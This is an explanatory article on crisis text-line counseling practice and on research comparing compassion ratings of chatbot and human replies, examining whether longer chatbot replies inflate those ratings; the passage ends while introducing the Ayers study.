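# Short turns in crisis counseling and the effect of length on compassion ratings of chatbots

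## Crisis conversations and compassion ratings

A crisis line is a service that people in acute distress can contact by phone, online chat or text message. Crisis counselors, who are trained volunteers or employees, answer these contacts. People who text the line are called texters. Counselors on text lines work in short turns. A turn is one message, or one uninterrupted stretch of speech, by one person in a conversation.

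According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, recent surveys suggest that nearly a quarter of American adults and 13 percent of adolescents have used AI for emotional support or advice on mental health. Psychologists have mostly studied the quality of this support by having people read and score written replies. Chatbots' replies tend to score higher for compassion and empathy than replies by humans, including trained crisis responders. They also tend to be longer, so it is unclear how much of the difference in scores is due to compassion and how much to length, and whether either has much to do with what helps a person in a crisis.

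### A crisis conversation

Crisis Text Line is a free American service that works entirely by text message. *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) reports that its conversations average 25 messages, with 29 words in a typical counselor message. The paper describes two aims that counselors have to balance throughout a conversation. One is to address what the texter has already said, for instance by rephrasing it, as in "You have a lot of things on your plate, between family and financial problems." The other is to move the texter towards a calmer state in which they can cope, as in "Can you think of anything that has helped when you've been stressed before?" A counselor who moves forward too eagerly may rush past the texter's distress, and one who only looks back may leave the texter going over the same worries. The service also trains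 counselors to prompt texters to come up with their own ways of coping instead of giving them recommendations.

The counselor also has to find out whether the person is in danger. The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), which binds the crisis centers in the American 988 network, requires counselors to ask about suicide in every conversation. Its supplemental guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, has counselors ask whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Counselors may choose their own wording, but the guide recommends asking within roughly five minutes, or within five to seven messages in chat and text. If the person reports suicidal thoughts, the counselor then assesses their desire to die, intent, capability and "buffers", the things that hold them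 back. If the person has already acted, the counselor first finds out whether an attempt is in progress.

Crisis Text Line (2020) describes a similar sequence of questions. The counselor asks about thoughts of suicide, then a plan, then access to the means, then whether the person intends to act within 24 to 48 hours. A counselor can't usefully ask all of this in one message, because each question depends on the previous answer.

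The conversation then turns to a next step that the person can take. In a safety plan, the counselor and texter work out together the warning signs, what has helped before, whom the person could contact and how to make the surroundings safer, such as by moving the means of suicide to another room. Counseling Today's *crisis counseling via text* (2021) reports that responders also help with goals unrelated to suicide and check in with the texter once more before the conversation ends. Responders call emergency services only as a last resort.

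### A rating study

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) used a fairly typical design to study written compassion in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. In most of their experiments, each participant read ten short first-person accounts, half about happy experiences and half about painful ones. Two finished replies appeared under each account, one by a human and one by ChatGPT. Participants rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether each reply reflected the emotional state in the account, was compassionate and was impersonal. The researchers reversed the impersonality score and averaged the three. Participants then picked the reply that better addressed the experience.

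The average of those answers is a compassion rating, which is a questionnaire score for how caring, understanding or empathic a reply seems. Only one of the three statements mentions compassion. The one about emotional state is closer to understanding, and a reply can be personal without being kind. Other studies use different questions and may call the result empathy. Psychologists disagree about what these words mean. The Association for Psychological Science describes a proposal by Mark Davis and his coauthors to separate taking another person's perspective, feeling what they feel, and compassion, which is concern for someone's welfare together with a wish to relieve their suffering. It therefore helps to check which questions each study used before comparing their scores.

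The participants in this study were outside raters, people who score a supportive reply addressed to someone else, the recipient. The researchers had created the accounts themselves, so no recipient was waiting for an answer and nobody wrote back.

Compassion ratings also depend on what raters know about the author. Researchers tell raters which replies came from a chatbot in a labelled condition, but not in a blind one. In their review of such research, *AI-Generated Empathy*, Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) find that people rate chatbots' wording higher but give a text a lower rating when they think a machine wrote it. Labelled ratings therefore mix opinions of the reply with opinions of its source, so blind ratings are easier to interpret when studying the effect of length.

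The chatbot advantage is the amount by which chatbot replies outscore human replies in a rating study. Since studies use different scales, researchers often convert the gap into an effect size, most commonly Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average chatbot score − average human score) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If chatbot replies average 4.0, human replies average 3.6 and the standard deviation is 0.8, then *d* is 0.4 divided by 0.8, or 0.5. In that case, a randomly chosen chatbot score would be higher than a randomly chosen human score about two times in three. By the usual benchmarks, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these values arbitrary and points out that a treatment that reliably lowered suicide rates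 would matter a great deal even with a *d* of 0.1.

When the same people score both replies, as they often do in this field, researchers may calculate *d* by dividing the average gap by the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores. That standard deviation is smaller when people who rate one reply highly also tend to rate the other highly. In the example above, if the two sets of scores correlated at 0.8, the differences would have a standard deviation of about 0.5, and *d* would be about 0.8. The gap would still be 0.4 points, but the effect would count as large instead of medium. Ovsyannikova and colleagues computed *d* this way in their first experiment, so their value isn't directly comparable with a *d* from a study that used separate groups of raters.

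### Two replies to the same message

In an invented example that combines the two settings, a man writes, "I lost my job on Monday and I haven't told my wife. I drive around all day pretending to be at work. I don't see the point anymore."

One possible reply has 25 words:

> Driving around for days, holding this by yourself, sounds exhausting. When you say you don't see the point anymore, are you having thoughts of suicide?

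Another has 200:

> I'm so sorry you're going through this. Losing a job is very hard, and it makes sense that you feel ashamed, frightened and worn out. Many people hide the news at first to protect the people they love, and doing so doesn't make you a dishonest person. It may help to take this in small steps. You could choose a quiet evening to tell your wife, and begin with "I have been afraid to tell you this." You might also write down your savings and bills, look into unemployment benefits this week, and ask one or two former colleagues about openings. Sleep, regular meals and a daily walk can make the days feel less shapeless. If the feeling that there is no point stays with you, please consider talking to a counselor or calling a crisis line, where someone will listen at any hour. It took courage to put this into words. Your worth doesn't depend on your job, this period won't last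 forever, and you don't have to face it alone.

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, sort the language of support into ten tactics. The short reply uses two of them, paraphrasing and questioning, and offers no advice or reassurance. "I don't see the point" might be about job hunting or about staying alive, and the counselor asks which he means. The reply is deliberately incomplete. Its value depends on the man's answer and what the counselor does with it, and it would give him little support if the exchange ended there.

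The long reply starts with sympathy and validation, which means telling someone that their feelings are normal or justified. It then moves to advice, information about crisis lines, and encouragement. The man can reread it tonight and use parts of it even if he never writes again. But its writer guessed at a lot, including whether he feels ashamed and what state his marriage is in, and mentioned the crisis line without finding out whether he needs it now.

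In the first of two studies by Gueorguieva and colleagues, three language models answered 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. The models paraphrased and validated in at least nine out of ten replies, and asked questions in between 1 and 11 percent, depending on the model. Across both studies, the models' replies averaged between 120 and 234 words. The people the researchers hired for the first study also averaged 234 words, so length depends on whether the writer expects a second turn as well as on who is writing.

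The long reply names more feelings and contains more suggestions than the short one, and only the short one ends in a question. If an outside rater who saw both scored the long reply higher, we could not tell from the score alone which difference was responsible.

### What length could be doing

The ratings may reflect length bias, a tendency to score a longer reply higher even when the extra words do not make it better. A rater might take 200 words as a sign of effort, whatever they contain. Length would then be a confounder. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) defines a confounder as a common cause of the two things under study, such as age, which makes both Alzheimer's disease and death more likely and so distorts estimates of how much the disease shortens life. Length does not cause a reply to come from a chatbot, so rating studies need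 a slightly broader definition. Here a confounder is a factor that differs between the groups and affects the score, but is not what the study is meant to measure.

Length might also be a mediator, a factor through which a real difference produces its effect. Schuler and colleagues give the example of diet: income and social position may affect heart disease partly through what people eat. Similarly, chatbots may acknowledge more of what a person has said, which takes more words. In that case, removing those words would also remove some of the compassion that raters were right to value.

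This affects how to read a comparison at equal length, in which researchers match the length of the replies, set it by instruction or adjust for it statistically. If an editor cut the savings, the bills and the daily walk from the long reply above, it would be much shorter and perhaps no less compassionate. If the editor cut the sentences about shame and hiding the news, the man might reasonably feel less understood. A statistical adjustment for word count treats both cuts alike. Schuler and colleagues stress that researchers generally cannot tell from the numbers alone which role a variable plays, and have to argue for it from what they know about the subject.

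Length bias could come from automated judges and reward models as well as human raters. An automated judge is a language model that scores or compares replies in place of a human rater. Developers train a reward model on human preferences and then use its scores to train a chatbot, so any bias toward length in those scores could affect what the chatbot writes.

### Three positions

People who come to this subject from crisis work tend to think short turns help the person in crisis, because they leave room to answer and let the counselor find out what is wrong. The rating studies support a second view, that chatbots write more compassionate replies than people do. A third view is that readers overrate longer replies, and that this explains some or all of the chatbots' advantage.

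These positions can all be partly true. A chatbot could be better than most people at putting sympathy into words, and raters could also score it somewhat higher because its replies are longer. Suppose it led by 0.4 points when replies were their usual lengths and by 0.2 when both sides wrote the same amount. The second and third positions would then each be partly right, subject to the doubt about mediators. The man in the example might still need someone to ask about suicide before anything else, whichever reply outside raters preferred. The positions conflict only in stronger versions, such as the claim that a high rating shows a chatbot would do better than a counselor on a crisis line.

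Three questions help to separate the positions. One is how much of the chatbots' advantage remains when replies are of equal length. If it disappears, that would favor the third position; otherwise, something other than word count would have to explain it. Another is whether longer messages help people in crisis. If texters fare better with counselors who write more, the case for short turns weakens and the raters' preference for length looks more sensible, provided that the counselors do not also differ in experience or in the difficulty of their conversations. The last is whether ratings of single replies measure support. If outside raters' scores do not track how recipients feel and what they do after a whole conversation, even a large advantage at equal length would be a finding about writing, with little bearing on crisis care.

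## The case for short turns in crisis counseling

Crisis services publish a lot of advice about listening and very little about how long a counselor's message should be. The clearest instruction to be brief comes from emergency psychiatry. *Verbal De-escalation of the Agitated Patient* (Richmond, Berlin and colleagues, 2012), written for a project of the American Association for Emergency Psychiatry, gives guidelines for calming agitated patients without force. It tells clinicians to use short sentences and simple words, and to give the patient time to absorb what was said and respond before they say more. The clinician listens, finds something to agree with, says what they would like the patient to do, and then listens again. Clinicians may need to repeat this loop a dozen times or more, which Richmond and colleagues estimate would take ten minutes at most, at under a minute per round.

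These guidelines are for face-to-face care, sometimes of people who may become violent. Someone who texts a crisis line may instead be quiet, exhausted or ashamed, but crisis lines teach a similar pattern of listening, checking and waiting.

### What the guidance asks for

988 Lifeline specifies when counselors should ask about suicide and what they need to find out, but its instructions on asking don't limit message length. Its *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Minimum Standards for Crisis Contact Centers* (2025), which apply to centers that want to join the network, don't set a limit either. Services may have stricter rules in unpublished training material.

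Crisis Text Line's *Texting FAQs* includes a sample conversation in which the counselor's longest message has 35 words. When the texter writes that anxiety and depression have ruined friendships and that ending up alone is scary, the counselor replies that the texter seems to have been carrying this for a while, and adds, "I imagine it's heavy." That reply has 15 words and contains no question or advice.

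The guidance doesn't set a number of questions per turn either. 988 Lifeline lets counselors decide whether to put its two required questions, about suicidal thoughts and self-harm, in one message. In its *SHUSH listening tips* for the public, the British helpline charity Samaritans recommends open questions, which need more than a yes or no, followed by "tell me more". Guidance on motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that helps people find their own reasons to change, is more cautious about questions. In *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)*, a manual for scoring recorded sessions, Miller (2000) warns that therapists with little empathy may ask many questions to collect facts without trying to understand how the client sees things.

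There is more agreement about waiting. Samaritans reminds listeners that they don't have to fill every silence and, according to the Irish news site The Journal, suggests counting to three after a pause in case the person has more to say. In Miller's system, a coder makes a separate pass through the recording just to time how long the therapist and client each talk. The coder also counts brief acknowledgments, such as "mm hmm" and "I see", which encourage the client to keep going. All of this is easier to apply to speech than to text, because a counselor on a text line often can't tell whether a silent texter is thinking, typing or gone.

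### What counselors write

*Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (Althoff, Clark and Leskovec, 2016) covers 80,885 conversations on a text line between November 2013 and November 2014. The paper does not name the service, but Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil identify it as Crisis Text Line, which they also studied. At the end of each conversation, the service asked texters whether they felt better, the same or worse. The 15,555 conversations with an answer averaged 42.6 messages and 19.2 words a message, counting both sides.

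Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil reported averages of 25 messages per conversation and 29 words per counselor message in a later collection of more than 1.5 million conversations. Texters' messages averaged 24 words. Counselors may have started writing fewer and longer messages, but we can't tell from these figures because the earlier averages leave out everyone who didn't answer the follow-up question. People who drop out after a few messages are probably less likely to answer it.

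The total amount of writing differs less. Multiplying the averages gives about 820 words per conversation in the earlier data. If counselors and texters sent equal numbers of messages, the later data give about 660 words, of which the counselor wrote roughly 360. A counselor may write about as much in a whole conversation as the chatbots that Gueorguieva and colleagues studied wrote in two or three replies. The texter, though, answers after about every 29 words from the counselor.

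That last figure applies only if counselors send one message at a time. If they often send two in a row, the texter has more to read before answering than the average. Counselors can also keep their turns short without writing less than the texter, since their messages in the later data were, on average, slightly longer than the ones they received.

### Phone, chat and text

Some of this brevity comes from the technology. Childhelp (2023), an American charity that runs a child abuse hotline, explains that people reach a text service through a phone number or short code and a chat service through a web page. Text messages may have a character limit. Crisis Text Line warns texters in its automated greeting that it can't receive messages longer than 160 characters, or about 30 words. In *Providing Emotional Support Over Text and Chat*, MacDonald (2016) describes working on a crisis service with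 a 140-character limit, where counselors sometimes had to split an opening message in two. He found it difficult to collect enough information for a suicide risk assessment in messages that short.

But character limits probably don't fully explain why counselors kept to two or three sentences, since they could write more. Crisis Text Line's warning is about messages from texters, and the longest counselor message in its sample conversation has about 175 characters. Counselor messages in the later dataset average 29 words, so many of them must also have exceeded 160 characters.

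Unlike a text counselor, a phone counselor can show warmth through tone of voice, murmur that they are listening, and stop as soon as the caller starts to speak. Phone calls also move faster. MacDonald puts an average call at about 20 minutes and a text or chat conversation at 45 to 60, because each person has to read, think and type before the other can continue. Crisis Text Line gives a range of 15 to 45 minutes. The slower pace is a reason to put more into each message, since a counselor who sends one small question at a time might need an hour to learn what a phone counselor learns in ten minutes.

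Workload can also keep messages short. The counselors in Althoff and colleagues' data handled about two conversations at once on average, which left less time to write long messages. The 988 Lifeline bars centers from managing demand by having counselors multitask in ways that disrupt a crisis conversation. In CrisisCrowd's 2023 survey of crisis counselors, some said their centers routinely asked them to keep certain calls and chats to 15 minutes, which many felt was far too short. When messages are short because a counselor is busy, we can't infer from their length whether short messages help. A fair case for brevity needs reasons that would still apply to a counselor with unlimited time and no character limit.

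### Reasons to keep turns short

One reason for short turns is that people under acute stress may find it harder to process language. Richmond and colleagues write that agitated patients may have this difficulty, and that complicated sentences can confuse them and escalate the situation. They cite no study for the claim. They also acknowledge that research on verbal de-escalation is limited and rarely describes specific techniques, so they relied on their own consensus as well as the literature.

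*Protocol for the management of psychiatric patients with psychomotor agitation* likewise recommends concise interaction, simple language and repetition. But the review *Alternatives to the Use of Mechanical Restraints in the Management of Agitation* found that the evidence for verbal de-escalation was of low quality and inconclusive, and that some recommendations rested mostly on expert opinion. Stronger evidence for de-escalation as a whole would still not show how much the short sentences contribute. The argument for short turns is plausible, but it is weaker for text than for speech because a texter can reread a message, while a patient in an emergency room has to follow speech as it comes.

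Short turns also leave the other person room to speak. In suggestions collected by Samaritans, people who have had suicidal thoughts mention being given time and being listened to without judgment. In text counseling, a long reply can keep the person waiting. At 40 words a minute, a counselor would need five minutes to type 200 words and less than one minute to type 25. A long reply may also raise so many subjects that the texter doesn't know which to take up.

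The available data don't show that texters write less when counselors write more, at least within the range of lengths that counselors use. Althoff and colleagues compared the 40 counselors whose texters most often felt better afterwards with the 40 whose texters least often did. When texters first explained their problem in similar ways, the more successful counselors replied with about 16 words on average and the less successful ones with 12. Texters then wrote back about 20 words to the more successful counselors and 19 to the others. Both groups of counselors wrote too little for us to infer how a texter would react to 200 words.

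Counselors also need a clear answer to the question about suicide. Suppose the 200-word reply to the man who lost his job had included that question, between the unemployment benefits and the daily walk. He might have written back that he had already applied for benefits. The counselor would not know whether he had missed the question or avoided it, and would have to ask again. The question is harder to overlook at the end of a short message, so the counselor can learn more from a failure to answer it. The answer can also be urgent. MacDonald writes that people sometimes text right after an overdose and readily disclose it, but only once the counselor asks.

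Crisis lines agree that counselors should ask about suicidal thoughts early and directly, but they differ on timing and wording. In an interview carried by Tri States Public Radio (2020), Nancy Lublin, then chief executive of Crisis Text Line, said its data supported asking between the eighth and twentieth message. The counselor should first express care, then ask whether the texter is thinking about killing themselves, or about death or dying, without using the word "suicide". 988 Lifeline recommends asking sooner, and its suggested question uses the word.

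Lublin said that satisfaction among texters rose from 85 to 87 percent in 2019, after the service told counselors always to ask about suicidal thoughts, and she gave the policy some of the credit. Without a comparison group, the two-point rise could have many other causes. Althoff and colleagues found that more successful counselors checked for suicidal thoughts in 13.5 percent of their replies to the texter's first account, compared with 10.3 percent for less successful counselors. This fits the advice to ask early, but the two groups may differ in many other ways. Neither finding shows whether the question works better in a short message.

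Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil measured how varied texters' replies were after particular phrases. When counselors asked whether the texter had "confided to anyone", the replies tended to be about possible confidants, such as a sister or friend. When counselors wrote that something "sounds frustrating", the replies covered a wider range. A counselor can therefore steer the conversation with a well-chosen question. Several questions and suggestions in one message would probably weaken this effect, but the study did not compare messages of different lengths.

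Short turns also let the counselor catch a misunderstanding before building on it. Richmond and colleagues suggest repeating what the patient has said, beginning with "Tell me if I have this right…" MacDonald finds that counselors have to ask more clarifying questions in writing because people misread each other without tone of voice.

Longer replies are riskier here because they usually contain more guesses. If a counselor makes five guesses about someone's life in one reply, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being right, there is about a 41 percent chance that at least one is wrong. If the man in the example is afraid of his wife, the advice about a quiet evening would be harmful. A counselor who makes one guess and waits for an answer can correct a wrong guess in the next message.

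Althoff and colleagues found some evidence for checking. They counted "check questions", phrases such as "that sounds like" that show the counselor's understanding without adding an opinion or advice. The more successful counselors used them in 12.6 percent of their replies to the texter's first account, compared with 4.1 percent for the less successful counselors, one of the largest differences in the comparison. This evidence supports checking, which tends to produce short turns, more directly than it supports short turns themselves.

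Finally, counselors try to hold back advice until the person wants it. Long replies often contain a lot of advice, so waiting keeps messages shorter. According to Counseling Today, Crisis Text Line's responders first explore the texter's existing support, such as self-care, friends and community, and may suggest outside resources if that support is limited. In the service's sample conversation, the texter mentions that writing helps, and the counselor encourages them to try it that night.

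Miller's manual distinguishes advice with permission from advice without it. A therapist can get permission by asking, "Would it be all right if I suggested something?" Asking takes an extra turn, but the therapist learns whether the client is ready to listen. A client who has already tried the obvious solution also gets a chance to say so.

Support for waiting to give advice comes mainly from professional consensus, and waiting too long may do harm. Althoff and colleagues used a statistical model to divide conversations into five stages, from introductions to wrapping up. The more successful counselors got through the early stages faster and spent more of the conversation on problem solving. A counselor can look for solutions with a texter early on without giving the texter a list of them.

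### When a short message seems cold

People who train counselors recognize that short replies can seem uncaring. In its web-chat training, Vera House, an American organization that supports survivors of domestic and sexual violence, asks volunteers to imagine sending a friend a long message and getting a one-word reply, which might make them wonder whether the friend cared. Volunteers can't nod or make eye contact online, so they have to show in words that they have understood. Outside raters also see only the words, which may be one reason crisis responders' replies score lower than chatbots'.

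MacDonald recommends naming the feeling explicitly. He contrasts "You just lost your dog?", which checks a fact, with the warmer "You sound really alone", which acknowledges an emotion and is one word shorter.

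## The case that chatbot replies are more compassionate

When people compare replies from a chatbot and a human without knowing who wrote which, they usually rate the chatbot's higher. The experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues are the most relevant to crisis counseling because some of the human writers were volunteers on a crisis line. Two reviews of other studies and a newer comparison with mental health professionals found a similar advantage for chatbots.

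### Four experiments on written compassion

The researchers preregistered the four experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. In total, 556 people took part. The first three experiments used all ten accounts described earlier, and the fourth used six.

The chatbot replies came from a version of GPT-4. The researchers gave it each account separately, asked for an appropriate empathetic response, and repeated this until they had five replies to every account, all of which they used.

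For the first two experiments, ten members of the public wrote a compassionate reply to each account. Three graduate students and four research assistants ranked the writers on the quality, emotional salience, relatability and level of detail of their replies, and the researchers kept the top five. For the other two experiments, the human writers were five volunteers from the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto who answer crisis phone calls. For each account, participants saw one chatbot reply and one human reply that the researchers drew at random from the five available.

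The table gives the compassion ratings, which average the three judgments described earlier on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Experiment | Participants | Human writers | Chatbot average | Human average | Gap when blind | Gap when labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | Selected laypeople | 4.08 | 3.50 | 0.58 | not tested |
| 2 | 197 | Selected laypeople | 4.06 | 3.60 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 247 | Crisis responders | 4.08 | 3.47 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
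| 4 | 58 | Crisis responders | 3.91 | 3.41 | not tested | 0.50 |

In the third experiment, about half the participants knew which reply came from the chatbot, and the average ratings of 4.08 and 3.47 combine both groups. Among those who didn't know, the gap was 0.83 points, and they preferred the chatbot's reply 74 percent of the time. Among those who did know, the gap was 0.38 points, and they preferred the chatbot's reply 62 percent of the time. Labeling the replies therefore cut the chatbot's ratings advantage by more than half, but participants still tended to prefer its replies.

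The gap was also wider for painful accounts than for happy ones, at 0.71 points against 0.51 in the third experiment. This supports the case for chatbots, since people mostly contact crisis lines about painful experiences. A simple preference for longer replies should produce about the same gap for both kinds of account, unless the chatbot's replies exceeded the humans' in length by more when the account was painful. The main text of the paper gives no word counts and doesn't adjust for length, so its figures don't show whether the wider gap is evidence against length bias.

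The fourth experiment tested why participants found the chatbot's replies more compassionate by having them rate each reply for understanding, validation and caring, with three questions on each. The gap was widest for caring, where the chatbot scored 3.24 and the crisis responders 2.69. The scores were 3.54 and 3.24 for validation, and 3.23 and 2.99 for understanding. (The paper gives the chatbot's overall average as 3.24, but the three scores average 3.34, so one of the published figures is probably wrong.) The responders came closest to the chatbot on understanding, where the questions covered paraphrasing and asking for more detail, which crisis lines teach. The questions on caring covered behaviors such as expressing emotion and offering comfort, which a writer can add to almost any reply with another sentence.

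Ovsyannikova and colleagues also estimated, in a mediation analysis, that these qualities accounted for part of the chatbot's lead in compassion. The result doesn't explain very much, because the same people gave both sets of scores, and validation and caring are close to what most of us mean by compassion. A participant who liked a reply for any reason, including its length, would probably have rated it higher on both.

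### What the crisis responders had to do

The human writers in the last two experiments were experienced at talking to people on the phone, where they can hear a caller's voice and ask what is wrong. For the study, they instead wrote a single reply to an account by a fictional person who could not answer. Five of the ten accounts were about happy events, which are not why people call a crisis line.

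The selected laypeople scored no lower for compassion than the crisis responders, and participants preferred neither group, which suggests that the task made little use of the responders' training. Selection may have helped the laypeople, who were the best five of ten, while the responders were five volunteers who answered an email. Ovsyannikova and colleagues suggest instead that time pressure and severe cases may limit professionals' empathy. That could be true on a night shift, but it is less convincing as an explanation of how they wrote ten replies to invented accounts.

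In the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders*, Ovsyannikova, who has volunteered on a crisis line, says chatbots pick up on fine details and don't tire. Tiredness probably didn't matter much in so short a task. Attention to detail is a more plausible explanation, and it would also make replies longer, because each detail takes a few words to acknowledge. Her coauthor Michael Inzlicht thinks chatbots can give people surface-level compassion that is useful in the moment, but can't provide the deeper care that gets to the root of a mental disorder.

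Another limit is that the third experiment used replies from only five crisis responders, so a single poor writer would have affected about a fifth of the human scores. With 247 raters, the experiment gives a fairly precise estimate of how people rated these replies, but a much less precise one of how they would rate crisis responders in general.

### Two reviews

The results fit a larger literature. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that all 19 effect sizes in *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review by Ong and colleagues, favored chatbots, with a mean Hedges' *g* (Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples) of 0.54. The review isn't fully independent of the Toronto experiments, because Inzlicht is one of its authors. Ong is also an author of the Gueorguieva paper.

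*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of replies to real patients and other people with health questions. It excluded invented scenarios, so its findings don't rest on the Toronto experiments. In 13 of the 15 studies, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the professionals. Across the 13 studies with data that could be pooled, chatbots had an average advantage of 0.87 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). The reviewers translate this into a 73 percent chance that the chatbot would seem more empathic in a head-to-head comparison. One of the studies, by Yonatan-Leus and Brukner, is fairly close to crisis work. It compared ChatGPT's answers to mental health questions on social media with those of licensed professionals, and ChatGPT scored 0.97 standard deviations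 higher.

The crisis responders trailed the chatbot by about one standard deviation under the formula given earlier, a larger gap than the average in either review. The gap is this large partly because each participant's score in the Toronto experiment was an average over ten replies. Averages vary less than single ratings, so the standard deviation is smaller and the same difference in ratings equals more standard deviations.

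The results pooled by Howcroft and colleagues also varied widely, from a lead of 2.08 for ChatGPT in replies to patients' complaints to a lead of 0.99 for human dermatologists. The reviewers estimate that chance does not explain 97 percent of the variation between studies. An average over such different settings is a poor guide to any particular one, and none of the 15 studies took place on a crisis line.

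Fourteen of the 15 studies also measured empathy with unvalidated questions, often a single rating of how empathetic a reply was. Maida and colleagues used the only validated questionnaire, a ten-item scale for medical consultations, and found a lead of 0.15 for ChatGPT over neurologists, the smallest lead for a chatbot among the pooled results. One study is limited evidence, but it is a reason to doubt that the chatbots' advantage would be as large on a better scale.

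The professionals wrote to their own patients, with access to their records, in only two of the 15 studies. ChatGPT led by 0.48 in one, and the dermatologists won in the other. Most of the human writers were therefore answering strangers and knew only what was in the message. A crisis counselor starts in the same position but learns more with each turn.

### Replies about verbal harassment

In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) studied support for people who receive abuse online. They collected 3,652 replies to six abusive comments, three of them mild, such as "You are an idiot", and three severe, such as "You deserve to die". The human writers were 604 laypeople, who imagined advising a friend, and 216 counselors, psychologists and psychiatrists, who imagined advising a patient. Four language models answered the same prompts.

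GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then scored all the replies for signs of empathy and gave the models' replies far higher scores. GPT-4o had written some of those replies itself, so the second study, in which people rated the replies, is better evidence. Its 431 participants imagined receiving one of the comments from a stranger and asking for support. Each participant read three replies, one by GPT-4o, one by a professional and one by a layperson.

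Participants rated how much they felt heard, listened to and understood, on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4o's replies averaged 5.43, the laypeople's 4.39 and the professionals' 4.15. The gap was wider for confidence in coping, where GPT-4o scored 5.45 and the two human groups 3.96 and 3.83. The coping questions included whether the reply helped the participant make and follow a plan, which favors a reply full of suggestions. When participants saw all three replies side by side, 68 percent chose GPT-4o's, rising to 81 percent for the severe comments.

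Unlike Ovsyannikova and colleagues, Bergner and colleagues accounted for length in the paper itself. GPT-4o's replies were longer on average, so the researchers added length to all their statistical models of the participants' ratings. None of the main results changed, and length didn't significantly predict any outcome.

This is evidence against the idea that length explains the advantage, but the choice of replies may have weakened the test. For each comment, the researchers chose three replies by each kind of writer, with word counts typical of that kind of writer. This probably left little variation in length within each group. If almost all the long replies in a study come from the chatbot, it is hard to determine statistically whether participants liked the chatbot's writing or the length. The estimated effect of length is then imprecise and can be statistically insignificant even if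 length matters.

How serious this is depends on how much the groups overlapped in length. The paper's main text gives no average word counts, but the two examples it prints by GPT-4o have roughly 75 and 95 words, and the two by professionals have roughly 85 and 80. If the 54 replies in the second study overlapped as much as these do, the adjustment is fairly convincing.

The example replies also differ in how much they depend on another turn. For the comment "You deserve to die", the professional offers sympathy and advice, and suggests that the two of them work through how the comment made the person feel. GPT-4o's reply contains a polite message to send to the harasser, followed by steps such as reporting the account and contacting friends. The professional's suggestion is only useful if the conversation continues, and the participants couldn't continue it.

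As in the Toronto study, professionals showed no visible advantage over laypeople. The two groups scored about the same for taking the person's perspective, and professionals scored lower for validating emotions (4.07 against 4.38). Training may improve empathy less than professionals believe, but it is at least as likely that writing a one-off reply doesn't require the skills they learned.

Most of the evidence also comes from older models. Nearly all the studies in Howcroft and colleagues' review used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and Bergner and colleagues used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Newer models may write warmer or shorter replies, so their advantage could be larger or smaller than these studies suggest.

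### Length as a way of showing care

Someone who accepts these results can grant that chatbots write more and argue that length is part of how people express care in writing. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that recipients may take a longer message as a sign of effort or concern. This is a reasonable inference in ordinary life. If you send two friends bad news and one writes back three paragraphs while the other sends a line, you learn something about how much time each was willing to give you. The Association for Psychological Science similarly describes empathy between people as something we value partly because it takes the other person's time, attention and emotional energy.

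A long reply is reasonable evidence of effort when a counselor writes it, because typing it takes several minutes. A chatbot can produce one in seconds. If blind raters credit the chatbot with effort because its replies are long, this part of its advantage in compassion ratings would be an illusion.

The labelled ratings put a rough limit on how much of the gap imagined effort can explain, because participants who know that a chatbot wrote a reply have little reason to credit it with effort. In the third Toronto experiment, the gap fell from 0.83 to 0.38 points when participants knew. Imagined effort can explain some of that drop, but probably not all of it, because people may also distrust sympathy from a machine. It is a weaker explanation for the remaining 0.38 points, although participants might still have favored the longer reply out of habit.

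A better argument for length is that the extra words often add content. The students and assistants who picked the best human writers for Ovsyannikova and colleagues counted detail in a reply's favor. When Bergner and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices, many mentioned that the reply suggested several things to do, as well as its validation and calm tone. The models suggested an average of 5.6 ways of coping per reply, compared with 1.3 for the human writers. On this view, length is a mediator, and participants had good reason to like some of the extra words.

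Howcroft and colleagues note that in two of the studies they reviewed, shorter chatbot replies seemed less empathic. In one, Soroudi and colleagues had medical students rate answers to questions about breast reconstruction. ChatGPT's full answers scored significantly higher than the clinicians' answers, but its brief ones did not. This could be because cutting an answer removes some of the care in it, or because the students simply gave higher marks to longer answers. The study was also small, so it may have missed a real advantage for the brief answers.

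The argument from content is strongest when the extra words respond to the particular person. A sentence about hiding the bad news from his wife would fit only a man who had done that, while "you don't have to face this alone" would suit almost anyone. Chatbot replies tend to follow a shared template, so we can't assume that most of their extra words are specific to the person.

A counselor can also show care at length over many short messages, each responding to what the texter has just said.

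## The case that length inflates the ratings

The study that first drew wide attention to chatbots' empathy compared replies of very different lengths. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where physicians volunteer answers to medical questions, and put them to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals judged each pair of replies without knowing who had written which, and they preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6 percent of the 585 evaluations. Based on the raters' average scores, 45.1 percent of the chatbot's replies were empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6 percent of the physicians'. The chatbot's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52.

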